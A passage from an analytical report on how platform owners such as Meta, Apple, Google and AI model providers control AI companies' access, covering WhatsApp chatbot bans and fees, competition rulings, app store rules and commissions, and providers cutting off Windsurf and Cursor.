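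Italy's competition authority was the first to stop Meta's ban. It was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp, and on November 25 it widened the case to include the new terms, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*. In December it ordered Meta to suspend the ban, and Meta exempted Italian phone numbers. Meta then announced that it would charge AI companies for each reply wherever the law required it to allow them on WhatsApp. In Italy, it set the rate at €0.0572 per reply from February 16, according to Neowin's *Meta to begin charging for third party AI chatbots on WhatsApp*.

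In Brazil, Luzia and Zapia complained to CADE on November 21. CADE's investigators suspended the ban on January 12, three days before it was due to take effect, and threatened Meta with a fine of 250,000 reais a day. They thought a complete ban was disproportionate because Meta AI would stay on WhatsApp. Meta changed its terms to comply but also went to court, and a judge soon put CADE's order on hold, so Meta could apply the ban. The court reversed itself on March 3. The next day Gomes voted to reject Meta's appeal within CADE and to make Meta readmit any assistants it had removed in the meantime.

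The European Commission opened its own case on December 4, at first leaving Italy to the Italian authority. It sent Meta a statement of objections, or formal charges, on February 9, according to the Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. On March 4 Meta published a policy that readmitted assistants for a fee. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, later dated the charges to March 6 and said Meta's offer had followed them. The February date must be right, because Meta had already made the offer by March 6.

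On April 15 the EU Commission sent Meta a second set of charges, over the fee, and extended its case to Italy. On June 9 it ordered Meta to restore the earlier free terms within five working days. Yeni Şafak's *Türkiye opens probe into Meta's AI practices, imposes interim measure* (2026) reported that month that Türkiye's competition authority had also ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival chatbots.

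| Phone numbers from | Access for competing assistants | Fee per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Exempt from the ban | €0.0572 from February 16 to May 12, 2026; free since |
| Rest of the European Economic Area (EEA) | Banned on January 15, readmitted on March 11 | €0.0490 to €0.1323, depending on the country, until May 12; free since |
| Brazil | Readmitted on March 11, after the court case | $0.0625 when introduced; still charged in October |
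| Türkiye | Readmitted on October 15 | Free |
| Other countries | Banned | |

The dates come mainly from Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026). The EEA is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only in countries where the law requires it. They therefore remain banned in the United States, where companies may generally refuse to deal with competitors, as Facebook did with Vine.

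### What 300 replies cost

The European rates varied from €0.0490 to €0.1323 per message, and the Brazilian rate was $0.0625, according to *Meta Opens WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots in Europe and Brazil*. Someone who gets ten replies a day receives about 300 a month. At these rates, the assistant's maker would owe Meta:

| Rate | Per reply | For 300 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest in Europe | €0.0490 | €14.70 |
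| Italy | €0.0572 | €17.16 |
| Highest in Europe | €0.1323 | €39.69 |
| Brazil | $0.0625 | $18.75 |

A standard subscription to an AI assistant costs about $20 a month. Meta's rate in Italy was $0.0691 per reply, so 300 replies a month would cost $20.73. The assistant's maker would lose money on a subscriber who used it that much, even if running the model cost nothing.

An assistant that most people use for free is in a worse position. If it has a million users who each get 300 replies a month, and 3 percent of them pay $20 a month, the company collects $600,000 a month and owes Meta $20.7 million. Under a ban, it would have no WhatsApp users but would owe Meta nothing. To break even on Meta's fee alone, it would have to limit users to an average of eight replies a month.

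The fee also depends on how an assistant writes. According to Meta's pricing page, three messages sent in answer to one question incur three charges. An assistant that sends several short texts, as people do, therefore costs its maker more than one that sends a single long message. In *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026), Poke's maker said it would accept "reasonable" charges but preferred a price per user. That would let it set a subscription price without guessing how much its customers would chat.

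Meta AI did not face this problem. Even if Meta had charged its own assistant the same fee, the money would only have moved from one part of the company to another.

Meta's other prices suggest that the fee was far more than the cost of delivering a message. Meta (2026) put the delivery charge for order updates in Brazil at 0.68 US cents and said that ordinary businesses would pay the same rate for replies from October. The Brazilian fee for AI companies was about nine times as high. It was also higher than the price of the AI agent that Meta sells to businesses for answering customers on WhatsApp. Meta estimates that price at 4 to 5 cents per message, including both AI processing and delivery.

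At 0.68 cents each, 300 replies would cost $2.04. A subscription service could afford that, though a free one might still struggle. Meta could therefore have charged a fee without driving every AI assistant off WhatsApp.

The companies' behaviour is some evidence that the fee worked as a ban. OpenAI's help page *1-800-ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT is available again on WhatsApp in the EEA, where access is free, but doesn't mention Brazil, where Meta charges. OpenAI may have other reasons for staying off WhatsApp in Brazil. But some chatbots kept operating in Italy after the fee began, according to Gomes, who wrote only about two weeks later.

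### Why the EU Commission ordered free access

The EU Commission can impose interim measures, temporary orders much like a court's injunction, while it investigates a company. It must show that the company appears at first sight to have broken competition law, and that there is an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. It had used this power only once since its current rules took effect in 2004, against the chip maker Broadcom in 2019. (Its press release on Meta gives the year as 2009, which is a mistake.)

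Gomes cites a rule from the economist Juliette Caminade for deciding when such orders make sense. An authority should act if the expected irreparable harm from waiting is greater than that from wrongly intervening. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that Meta broke the law, that leaving an illegal ban in place for three years would do lasting damage of 100, and that stopping a legal one would do damage of 20. The expected harm is then 60 from waiting and 8 from acting, so the authority should act. But if excluded assistants could easily recover, so that the damage from an illegal ban was only 10, the expected harm from waiting would be 6 and the authority should not intervene.

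The EU Commission's case has three parts, set out in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026):

1. Meta appears to have dominated the market for consumer messaging apps in the EEA since at least January 2023.
2. It appears to have abused that position by refusing access to something it had developed for other companies and previously opened to them. The later fee was "in practice equivalent" to the ban.
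3. The market for AI assistants is at a stage when small companies can still challenge large ones, and they may not be able to later.

The EU Commission published the full decision on October 20, 2026. In it, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified removing them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

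The first part is the easiest to accept, because people use the messaging app their friends use. The second depends on a distinction in EU law between refusing access and withdrawing it. A dominant company that has never shared something usually has to share it only if competitors cannot do without it. The law firm Steptoe points out that the test can be easier to meet when a company withdraws access it had already given, especially to something it chose to open.

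A recent judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen, supports the EU Commission. Google had refused to let an electric-car charging app work with the system. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice held that such a refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without access, provided the owner built the platform for other companies to use. Meta built the WhatsApp Business API for other companies but says it did not build it for chatbots, and the courts will have to decide how much that matters. Steptoe expects the final decision to depend on whether assistants need WhatsApp, but if the courts apply the Android Auto judgment, Meta could lose even if assistants can do without it.

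The argument about urgency is strong for small companies but weaker for the market as a whole. Luzia could lose most of its Brazilian users, and a European start-up that depended as heavily on WhatsApp might close before a final decision. But ChatGPT kept growing even though it was absent from WhatsApp in Europe for about six months and is still banned from it in most of the world. Keeping assistants off WhatsApp seems more likely to have left Meta AI with only a few large competitors than to have given it the whole market.

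The EU Commission used ordinary competition law rather than the Digital Markets Act (DMA), although the DMA covers WhatsApp. Steptoe explains that none of the DMA's duties applies to this case. The DMA requires a gatekeeper to open its messaging service to other messaging services, but not to let AI assistants use an API meant for businesses. Android's assistant functions, by contrast, fell under an existing DMA duty.

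### Meta's defence

Meta told CADE that it had designed the API for businesses to talk to customers, and that chatbots were overloading it. Meta cited three outages and said that chatbot users also needed constant support. Gomes replied that Meta had offered no technical evidence linking the outages to chatbots.

Two of the other replies to Meta are less convincing. Gomes thought the problem couldn't be urgent if Meta had given existing assistants three months to leave, but a company may be able to handle a growing load for three months and not for years. He also noted that nobody had reported damage to WhatsApp in Italy after chatbots stayed there, but Italy is one country and some assistants had left.

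Meta's fee is a bigger problem for this defence. If chatbots were threatening the system, readmitting them for a fee would help only if the fee reduced their use or paid for more capacity. A fee that drove most of them away would protect the system, but the EU Commission objected to that effect. If Meta needed money for capacity, it could have explained why a chatbot's reply in Brazil should cost nine times as much to deliver as an order update. It could also have limited how many messages each assistant sent.

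Gomes gave weight to Zuckerberg's public statement encouraging outside developers to bring AI services to Meta's apps. Luzia and Zapia called the statement the start of a strategy of inviting competitors in, copying them and then removing them. The invitation makes it harder for Meta to argue that chatbots were misusing the API. But it did not amount to a promise of permanent free access, and Meta may not have had general-purpose competitors in mind.

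Meta also argued that people can reach assistants through apps and websites. This is largely true of ChatGPT, as its growth shows, but less true of Luzia. These alternatives also mostly depend on Apple and Google. In Brazil, Meta submitted user figures for Luzia's and Zapia's own apps, but Gomes left them for the full investigation. The figures could decide the case, and he accepted that CADE might review its order if most people turned out to use those apps.

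Meta's best argument is that the European companies that pay to use WhatsApp are subsidizing AI companies that don't. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) quotes Meta's statement that the EU Commission had decided that "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" could use a paid product for free. In June this argument was only partly fair, because the European companies paid for templates but not for replies, and most assistants sent only replies. Since October 1, however, Meta has charged other businesses for replies too, so a European bakery now pays to answer a customer's question about bread, while OpenAI can answer it without paying Meta.

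In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said the EU Commission was asking Meta only to do what it had been doing until January. The Commission chose to return to the old terms because it was trying to act quickly, and setting a fair price would have meant examining Meta's costs. But now that Meta has a general price for replies, charging assistants that price seems fairer than letting them use the API free. In Brazil, this would cut the fee for assistants by about 90 percent.

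Meta's conduct could have been rational. Because WhatsApp is free, Meta gains little from a good outside assistant on it, and would rather people used Meta AI. Gomes considers the objection that removing chatbots would only make WhatsApp less attractive, but he thinks exclusion becomes more plausible once the platform owner offers a substitute.

### Who came back, and for how long

Meta stopped charging in the EEA on May 13, four weeks before the EU Commission's order. Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots* reports that Meta had offered a free month. A month was of little use to a company deciding whether to rebuild a service and win back its users. Two days after the order, Poke's maker said its assistant would return in Europe.

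ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in Europe on July 13, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. People can send it text, pictures and voice messages, within usage limits set by OpenAI. They can also link the chat to a ChatGPT account, which gives OpenAI a way to keep those users if Meta removes ChatGPT again. The Decoder mentions Copilot and Perplexity only as assistants that Meta had removed.

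In Brazil, AI companies can bring their assistants back to WhatsApp but must pay Meta. CADE's January order also forbade Meta to introduce new terms that would have a similar effect to the ban, even indirectly, so the fee may breach the order. In March, Gomes did not say that it did, but he asked the investigators to study whether charging could exclude competitors. In October, Meta still listed Brazil as a country where it charged AI companies.

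Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August 2026, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. Meta has one encouraging precedent, from 2001, when the EU Commission imposed interim measures on IMS Health, a company that sold data on medicine sales. The court suspended the measures within months, according to Steptoe, because it had serious doubts about the legal reasoning and thought the harm could be repaired. The Commission later withdrew them. Unlike Meta with WhatsApp, IMS Health had never opened the disputed system to its competitors, so the precedent helps Meta more on urgency than on the refusal of access itself.

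Unless a court intervenes, the EU order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its yearly turnover, plus daily penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover. If the European Commission clears Meta, the company could ban assistants in Europe again or bring back the fee. A start-up that builds on WhatsApp today therefore has at most about two and a half years of guaranteed free access.

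## App store approval, rules and commissions

Meta argued that an assistant shut out of WhatsApp can still reach people through its own app. But on an iphone, that app usually has to pass Apple's review, and Apple keeps up to 30 percent of what customers pay in the app. Google Play has similar rules on Android, although Google cut its fees in 2026 and Android users can install apps from other sources.

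### Review before release

Apple checks every new app and every update before releasing it. Its *App Review Guidelines* tell developers to submit a finished version, give reviewers a working account and keep their servers running during the review.

Apple's reviewers see only a few of the answers that a chatbot might give. The model provider can also replace the model after approval, and Apple doesn't review that change because the model runs on a server. Apple therefore has to judge an AI app largely by its safeguards.

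The guidelines leave Apple wide discretion. On offensive content, Apple quotes a Supreme Court justice's remark, "I'll know it when I see it". It also warns that "new apps presenting new questions may result in new rules at any time". A company with a new kind of AI product may have to build it before finding out whether Apple will allow it.

AI coding tools have also lengthened the wait for App Store review. The OECD's *AI-Powered Vibe Coding Overwhelms Apple's App Store Review Process* (2026) reports an 84 percent rise in App Store submissions and approval delays of up to 30 days. The summary is AI-generated and gives no typical delay, so it is weak evidence of what most developers experience.

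In June 2026 Apple tightened its rule against spam. According to MacRumors' *App Store Review Guidelines*, Apple may now remove apps in crowded categories if their makers don't improve them or few people want them. The many small companies that sell nearly identical chat apps built on the same rented models look vulnerable. Even an approved app can be hard to find, and one of xAI's complaints against Apple was about Grok's place in the App Store rankings.

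### Content and age ratings

Apple requires apps with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, let users report it and let them block abusive people. In autumn 2026 Apple clarified that this rule covers sexual images of real people made without their consent, including those made with AI. Apple's developer news item *Siri AI is now open to all developers* also describes apps that hid a "nudification" function during review and revealed it after approval. Apple can remove such apps and expel their developers.

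Google Play has required since 2024 that apps which generate content with AI let users report offensive output without leaving the app.

Such rules are easier to enforce against an obscure app than a famous one. In January 2026, after Grok had generated sexualised images of real women and children, three US senators asked Apple and Google to remove Grok and X from their stores. Neither company did so at the time, and xAI restricted the feature. Apple and Google would probably have removed a small image app with the same fault, but removing X would have penalised millions of people who used it for other things.

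Age ratings can also change what an AI company builds. Since November 16, 2026, Apple has asked developers to declare whether an app has a virtual companion that engages users in sexual or romantic content. Apps with such a companion are rated at least 18+. The rating covers the whole app, so a general assistant with one flirtatious character could lose its teenage users, and its maker may prefer to drop the character.

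Apple also says it may review medical apps more closely if they could give inaccurate information. This could include any chatbot that answers questions about symptoms.

### Sending personal data to an outside model

In November 2025 Apple added AI to its rule on sharing personal data. APH Networks' *Apple's New App Store Rules Take Aim at Personal Data Sharing* quotes the rule, which requires developers to disclose when an app shares such data with other companies, "including with third-party AI, and obtain explicit permission before doing so".

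The rule mainly affects application companies. If someone types a diary entry into a notes app that uses Claude, the notes company has to tell them the text will go to Anthropic and get their permission first. The rule affects ChatGPT's app less because it sends text to OpenAI, the company the user has already chosen. An app that uses Apple's on-device model doesn't send the text to anyone, so the rule gives developers another reason to use Apple's model.

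Asking permission is reasonable here, since few people would guess that a notes app sends their diary to another company, but complying can be difficult. In *iOS App Review*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer complained that Apple kept rejecting an app for the same reason despite improvements. Apple's reviewers said the app didn't clearly explain what data it sent, identify the recipient and ask permission. The developer said the AI feature was an optional paid extra and that the app took account of each user's consent. An outsider can't tell who was right without seeing the consent screen, but the developer evidently couldn't work out from Apple's message how to satisfy the reviewers.

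### Apps that write other apps

Apple's guideline 2.5.2 prohibits apps that "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Otherwise a developer could submit a harmless app and turn it into something else after approval. Apple makes a limited exception for apps that teach programming, provided users can see and edit all the code.

This rule conflicts with "vibe coding", in which people describe a program in ordinary words and an AI model writes it. A vibe-coding app on a phone is most useful if people can try the new program there, but Apple has not reviewed it.

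Anything, a vibe-coding company, had raised $11 million at a valuation of $100 million before it released its iPhone app in November 2025. Apple approved the app but began blocking its updates in December. In March 2026 The Information reported that Apple was also blocking updates to two similar apps, Replit and Vibecode.

Dhruv Amin, Anything's co-founder, tried to comply by showing the new programs in a web browser instead of inside the app. Apple blocked that update too and removed the app on March 26, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). Anything was back in the App Store by April 3. Apple removed it twice in total during the dispute.

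Apple said it objected only to apps that broke particular guidelines or its developer licence, not to vibe coding itself (9to5Mac, *Apple steps up crackdown on vibe coding apps, pulls ‘Anything’*). Anything's developers accused Apple of using outdated guidelines to shut out a new generation of app creators (9to5Mac, *Developers behind vibe coding app Anything detail next steps after months-long fight*).

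Apple has the better argument about the original app, because running unreviewed programs inside it is close to what the rule forbids. Its refusal of the browser version is harder to defend. Apple recommends the web to developers whose ideas don't suit the App Store, and Safari routinely runs unreviewed programs from websites. Apple also has a separate guideline, 4.7, for chatbots, plug-ins and "mini apps", so it already allows some software that wasn't part of the app it reviewed.

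Apple's motive is uncertain. Apple earns no commission on programs that people run from Anything or the web, which gives it a reason to discourage them. But Amin says people have used Anything to publish thousands of apps in the App Store, and Apple can earn money from those.

Moving to another iPhone app store would not have exempted the app Anything from guideline 2.5.2. Apple allows other stores in the EU and Japan and waives many of its content rules for apps sold through them, but it still checks those apps and applies 2.5.2.

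### What Apple and Google charge

Apple requires app makers that sell digital features or subscriptions inside an app to offer them through its in-app purchase system. A company may let customers use a subscription they bought on its website, but it must generally sell the same subscription in the app too.

Apple's rules treat human and AI services differently. An app that connects a student with a human tutor for a live lesson can take payment by card and owe Apple no commission. If an AI model gives the lesson, the app has to offer it through in-app purchase. Credits bought through in-app purchase may not expire, so a company that sells credits for 100 AI-generated images has to supply the images whenever the customer asks, whatever they cost to produce by then.

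Apple's standard commission is 30 percent, and 15 percent for small businesses, according to FoxData's *Google Play Store Opens External Billing*. The rate on a subscription also falls to 15 percent after the customer's first year. In Taiwan, Apple cut the standard rate to 26 percent on October 31, 2026, after talks with the competition authority.

On June 30, 2026, Google lowered its service fee for subscriptions in the United States, the UK and the European Economic Area. It now charges 10 percent on all auto-renewing subscriptions (Google, 2026). It adds 5 percent if the customer pays through Google's own billing system, according to Outlook Respawn's *Google Play revamps billing with lower developer fees*.

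Google's *Service fees* states that 99 percent of the developers who pay a fee qualify for a rate of 15 percent or less. This figure weights all those developers equally, from hobbyists to OpenAI, regardless of their sales.

### The commission on a $20 subscription

Suppose an AI assistant costs $20 a month, and the average subscriber uses $8 of computing.

| Where the customer subscribes | Store's commission | Left after computing |
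|---|---|---|
| On the web | $0 | $12 |
| In the app, at 15% | $3 | $9 |
| In the app, at 30% | $6 | $6 |

If a company charges $20 for a product that costs it $8 to provide, a 30 percent commission takes $6, half of the $12 it would otherwise keep. To keep the full $12, the company would have to charge about $28.57, of which the store would take $8.57.

If an ordinary app also charges $20 but costs only $1 per subscriber to serve, a 30 percent commission reduces what is left from $19 to $13, or by about a third. The store takes the same $6 per subscription from each company, but the AI company had less left before the commission. If its computing cost rose above $14 per subscriber, it would lose money on every subscription sold at that commission.

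A commission also changes the best price for an AI product more than for ordinary software. With price P, commission rate t and computing cost c, the company keeps (1 − t)P − c from each subscriber. If c is zero, a 30 percent commission leaves the company 70 percent of its sales at any price, so the price that maximizes revenue is still the best one. If c is $8, the company must charge $11.43 to cover it after the commission, which gives it a reason to raise its price and accept fewer customers. AI companies therefore have more reason to pass part of the commission on to customers than developers of ordinary software, who bear most of it themselves.

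AI companies don't always charge more in their apps to cover app store commissions. In 2025 ChatGPT Plus cost about $20 both on the web and in the iPhone app, so OpenAI absorbed Apple's commission.

The store's payment system can still be worth the commission. Many people will confirm a purchase with a glance at their phone but give up when a website asks for a card number. If ten out of 100 interested people would subscribe in the app but only four on the web, the company is left with $60 a month from the app at a 30 percent commission and $48 from the web.

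Google doesn't pay another company a commission on its own platform, and neither does Meta on WhatsApp, but Google owes Apple a commission when it sells a Gemini subscription through the iPhone app. Lower commissions would help OpenAI and smaller companies, but they would also give platform owners more reason to launch competing products.

The amount a company pays in commissions depends on how many customers buy through the stores. The data firm Appfigures estimated that people spent $1.35 billion through ChatGPT's phone apps in the first seven months of 2025. OpenAI's revenue in that period was reportedly about $5.3 billion, and its finance chief said in 2024 that consumer subscriptions made up about three quarters of revenue. If that proportion still held, the stores handled about a third of ChatGPT's consumer subscription revenue. This rough estimate combines figures from different sources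 and could easily be off by ten percentage points.

If about a third of OpenAI's consumer subscription revenue came through the app stores, a 30 percent commission would give the stores about a tenth of the total. A start-up that offers only a phone app might make all its sales through them.

### Epic v. Apple

A company can avoid much of the commission by telling app users about a cheaper price on its website. Apple long forbade this inside apps. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued, and in 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to let American developers add buttons and links to other ways of paying.

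Apple allowed the links in January 2024 but charged 27 percent on purchases made within seven days of a tap, or 12 percent for small developers and subscriptions in their second year. Developers also had to pay for card processing, which the store's charge covers for in-app purchases. The table below adds a typical card fee of 2.9 percent plus 30 cents, or 88 cents on $20, to the earlier example.

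| How the customer pays | Store's fee | Left after computing and card fees |
|---|---|---|
| Apple in-app purchase, 30% | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Link from an iPhone app, Apple's 2024 rate of 27% | $5.40 | $5.72 |
| Link, Apple's proposed rate of 15% | $3.00 | $8.12 |
| Link, no fee (the US rule now) | $0 | $11.12 |
| Google Play's billing, 15% in total | $3.00 | $9.00 |
| Link from an Android app, 10% | $2.00 | $9.12 |

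Apple's 27 percent commission on purchases made through the link left the company with less than it would have kept using Apple's own payment system, so it had no financial reason to use the link. Meta later imposed a similar barrier when it let AI assistants back onto WhatsApp but charged a fee that few could afford.

On April 30, 2025, Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in wilful contempt of the order and barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding that December but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far. It said Apple could charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links, once the lower court approved a rate, according to Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026).

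Two proceedings are now running at once. On August 13, 2026, Apple asked the lower court to approve commissions of 15 percent for most apps, 10 percent for subscription renewals and certain partners, and 5 percent for small businesses. Epic says Apple's own figures don't justify any commission. The Supreme Court refused the same day to pause the fee case (Mendes, 2026, *Apple proposes commissions of up to 15% for off-App Store purchases*). The two companies are still disputing evidence, and Apple has until December 8 to hand over a sample of 3,200 documents it had withheld (Levytam, 2026, *Judge Orders Apple to Produce 3,200-Document Sample for Epic Games*).

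The Supreme Court has agreed to hear Apple's appeal against the contempt finding, with arguments set for January 11, 2027. It will consider whether a judge can hold a company in contempt for violating the spirit of an order whose text didn't mention the conduct. Apple is right that the 2021 order did not mention commissions. But if Apple wins on that ground, companies will have more reason to look for gaps in court orders.

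Indie Tooling expects a ruling by mid-2027. If Epic wins, the lower court will set a fee based on Apple's costs. If Apple wins, it will still have to allow links but could charge more for them, perhaps close to its old rates. An AI company can sell through links without a fee for now, but it would be unwise to set long-term prices that assume this will last.

### Epic v. Google

Epic also sued Google and won. In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to open Google Play to competing stores in the United States and to let developers use other payment systems. The companies later proposed a milder settlement. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist advising the court, thought this was unlikely to help competing stores overcome Google Play's lead in users and apps soon enough, according to press reports collected in *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026).

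Google and Epic withdrew the settlement in July 2026, so the original order applies. Since July 22, Google has had to carry competing stores inside the US version of Google Play. It must also give them its app catalogue, except for apps whose developers opt out (Siddiqui, 2026, *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week*). In August, Judge Donato gave Google a week to remove extra taps and warning screens that made the other stores harder to install, according to *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install* (Stanciuc, 2026).

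A competing store could offer AI companies a lower commission, but only for customers who use it. John Gruber, who writes about Apple, guesses that the big app developers will opt out. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably gain more from lower fees on links, because many of their customers already know the products and don't need another store to find them.

Google's announced fee removes most of that gain. In the example, the company keeps only 12 cents more by linking to its website than by using Google's own billing, and some customers would give up on the way there. Google describes the programme for other payment methods as optional, and at these fees many developers have little reason to join.

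### The EU's €430 million fine

In the EU, the DMA requires large app stores to let developers tell customers about cheaper offers, free of charge, and direct them to those offers. On July 23, 2026, after an investigation of more than two years, the European Commission fined Google €430 million for breaking this rule on Google Play. It had fined Apple €500 million in April 2025 over similar restrictions in the App Store.

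The EU Commission found that Google restricted how developers could promote offers elsewhere, including in other app stores. It accepted that a store may charge for helping a developer find a new customer, but objected that Google charged too much and for too long.

The total commission on a subscription depends heavily on how long the store may charge it. If someone pays $20 a month for two years, a 10 percent fee comes to $48 if it applies to every payment, but $12 if it applies only to the first six months. The case for charging any fee is also weaker when someone installs ChatGPT after hearing about it from a friend, because Google Play delivered the app but didn't attract the customer.

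Google had 60 days to comply. The EU Commission called Google's new terms "good progress" but said it still had to assess them.

Apple changed its European terms on October 1, 2026. Apps may now offer another payment method alongside Apple's. For apps that people get outside the App Store, Apple charges 5 percent on digital sales, or $1 on a $20 subscription.

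## When the model provider is the platform owner

Programmers mostly work on desktop computers and can subscribe to their tools on the web, so a company that sells an AI coding tool can largely avoid Apple and Google. But unless it trains its own model, it has to rent one, often from a company that sells a competing tool. Each request to the model provider includes a key, a long password that identifies the tool's seller. The provider uses the key to measure the seller's use and charge for it, and can also limit the number of requests made with that key or refuse them all.

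### Cutting off Windsurf and Cursor

Windsurf sold a code editor in which an AI model could write and change programs. In early June 2025, Anthropic cut most of the Claude capacity it sold to Windsurf, with less than five days' notice. The press had reported that OpenAI was buying Windsurf for $3 billion, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan confirmed that this was the main reason. He said it would be "odd" for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). He also said Anthropic was short of computing power. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, had wanted to pay for full capacity, but Anthropic was reserving it for "sustainable partnerships", according to *Gemini 2.5 Pro June update now available in preview*.

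Windsurf soon found other companies that could supply the older Claude models. Its free users lost direct access and had to enter a key they had bought from Anthropic. The American Bazaar reported that Windsurf also had no direct access to the new Claude 4 models, while the competing tools Cursor, Devin and GitHub Copilot seemed to have had it from launch. That probably hurt Windsurf more, since programmers can easily switch to a tool that has the newest model.

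OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Techzine's *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic* (2025) noted at the time that nobody had confirmed the sale, and it fell through in July. Google hired Mohan and paid about $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology. Cognition, which makes Devin, bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained access to Claude. Anthropic had a reasonable case for not supplying a competitor when it couldn't serve everyone, but it restricted Windsurf's access in anticipation of a sale to OpenAI that never happened.

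Cursor, the best-known of these tools, lost a supplier after a completed sale. In August 2026 SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. On August 28 OpenAI announced that it would end its contract to supply Cursor and proposed to shut off access on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed, 11 weeks, but would not supply Cursor with its upcoming model, Astra, or later ones.

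OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms. It wrote that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Elon Musk bought the social network, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Cursor handles large numbers of OpenAI's answers, so an owner would be well placed to collect them. But OpenAI also sells Codex, a competitor to Cursor, and had been fighting Musk in court for years, so it would have had commercial reasons to drop Cursor even if Musk's companies had kept to their agreements.

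Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, thinks OpenAI's decision gave it less leverage than it seemed to, because since July Cursor had been offering Grok 4.5, which it developed with SpaceX's AI division. She also notes that the EU's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider drops them. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, adds that people could still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own keys, though some features work only with models that Cursor supplies. In November, Grok was the only model named in the main menu of Cursor's website (Cursor, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*).

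Anthropic has more reason than OpenAI to stay on good terms with Cursor's owner, SpaceX. Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX and is its largest customer, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all of that computing power, according to the filing for Anthropic's stock market listing, and neither company can give notice before January 2027. If Anthropic cut off Cursor, it would provoke a company whose computing power it needs to run its own models.

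### Retiring a model

A provider can also withdraw a model from all its customers at once. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 through its API in February 2025 and removed it that July. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model.

Replacing a model is the mildest of the provider's powers, because the new model is usually better and often cheaper, but the switch still creates work. Suppose an accounting tool uses a model to read invoices and return only a date and an amount, which another program enters in the books. A new model might add a sentence before the date and break the second program. The company has to rerun its tests, rewrite its instructions and check the results, all on the provider's schedule.

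### Claude Code, Codex and Cursor

Cursor began in 2023 as a code editor that predicted what a programmer would type next. It used models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and OpenAI's start-up fund was an early investor. In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that takes an instruction, finds the relevant files in a project and edits them. OpenAI released Codex, a similar product, that spring.

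According to *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, a Chinese history of Cursor by 鲍, Anthropic's managers privately assured Cursor's that Claude Code was more of a research project than a major business. A year after its release, Claude Code had annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a year) of $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor. If this account is accurate, Anthropic may have been sincere at the time. But like any platform owner that promises restraint, it had more reason to break its promise as the market grew.

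Anthropic once depended heavily on Cursor for revenue. An employee quoted in 鲍's account said Cursor had supplied 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its early days. By July 2026, Anthropic's annualised revenue was $65 billion, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Cursor's annualised revenue was $4 billion in June, according to Amplifying's profile, *Cursor*. Even if Cursor had spent all its revenue on Claude, it would have accounted for about 6 percent of Anthropic's sales.

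Cursor's revenue doubled between February and June 2026 despite competition from Claude Code. TMTPost's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* put Codex at 20 million active users in August. The six developers and founders Garfinkle (2026) spoke to for *Cursor’s crossroads* all used some combination of Cursor, Claude Code, Codex and other products. But one of Cursor's investors told Garfinkle that several start-ups in his portfolio were moving away from Cursor.

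Providers have also entered markets far from programming. In early 2026 Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do legal work such as reviewing contracts, and shares in Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and an AI assistant for lawyers, fell by about 16 percent in a day. The fall reflects investors' fears rather than customers' behavior, and lawyers may well keep paying for databases that Anthropic doesn't have.

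### The price squeeze

Model providers sell the same model in two ways. Application companies pay the API price for the text that the model reads or writes. People who use the provider's own coding tool can pay a flat monthly fee, with a usage limit that most never reach. Garfinkle says Cursor "effectively pays retail" for models that Anthropic gets wholesale.

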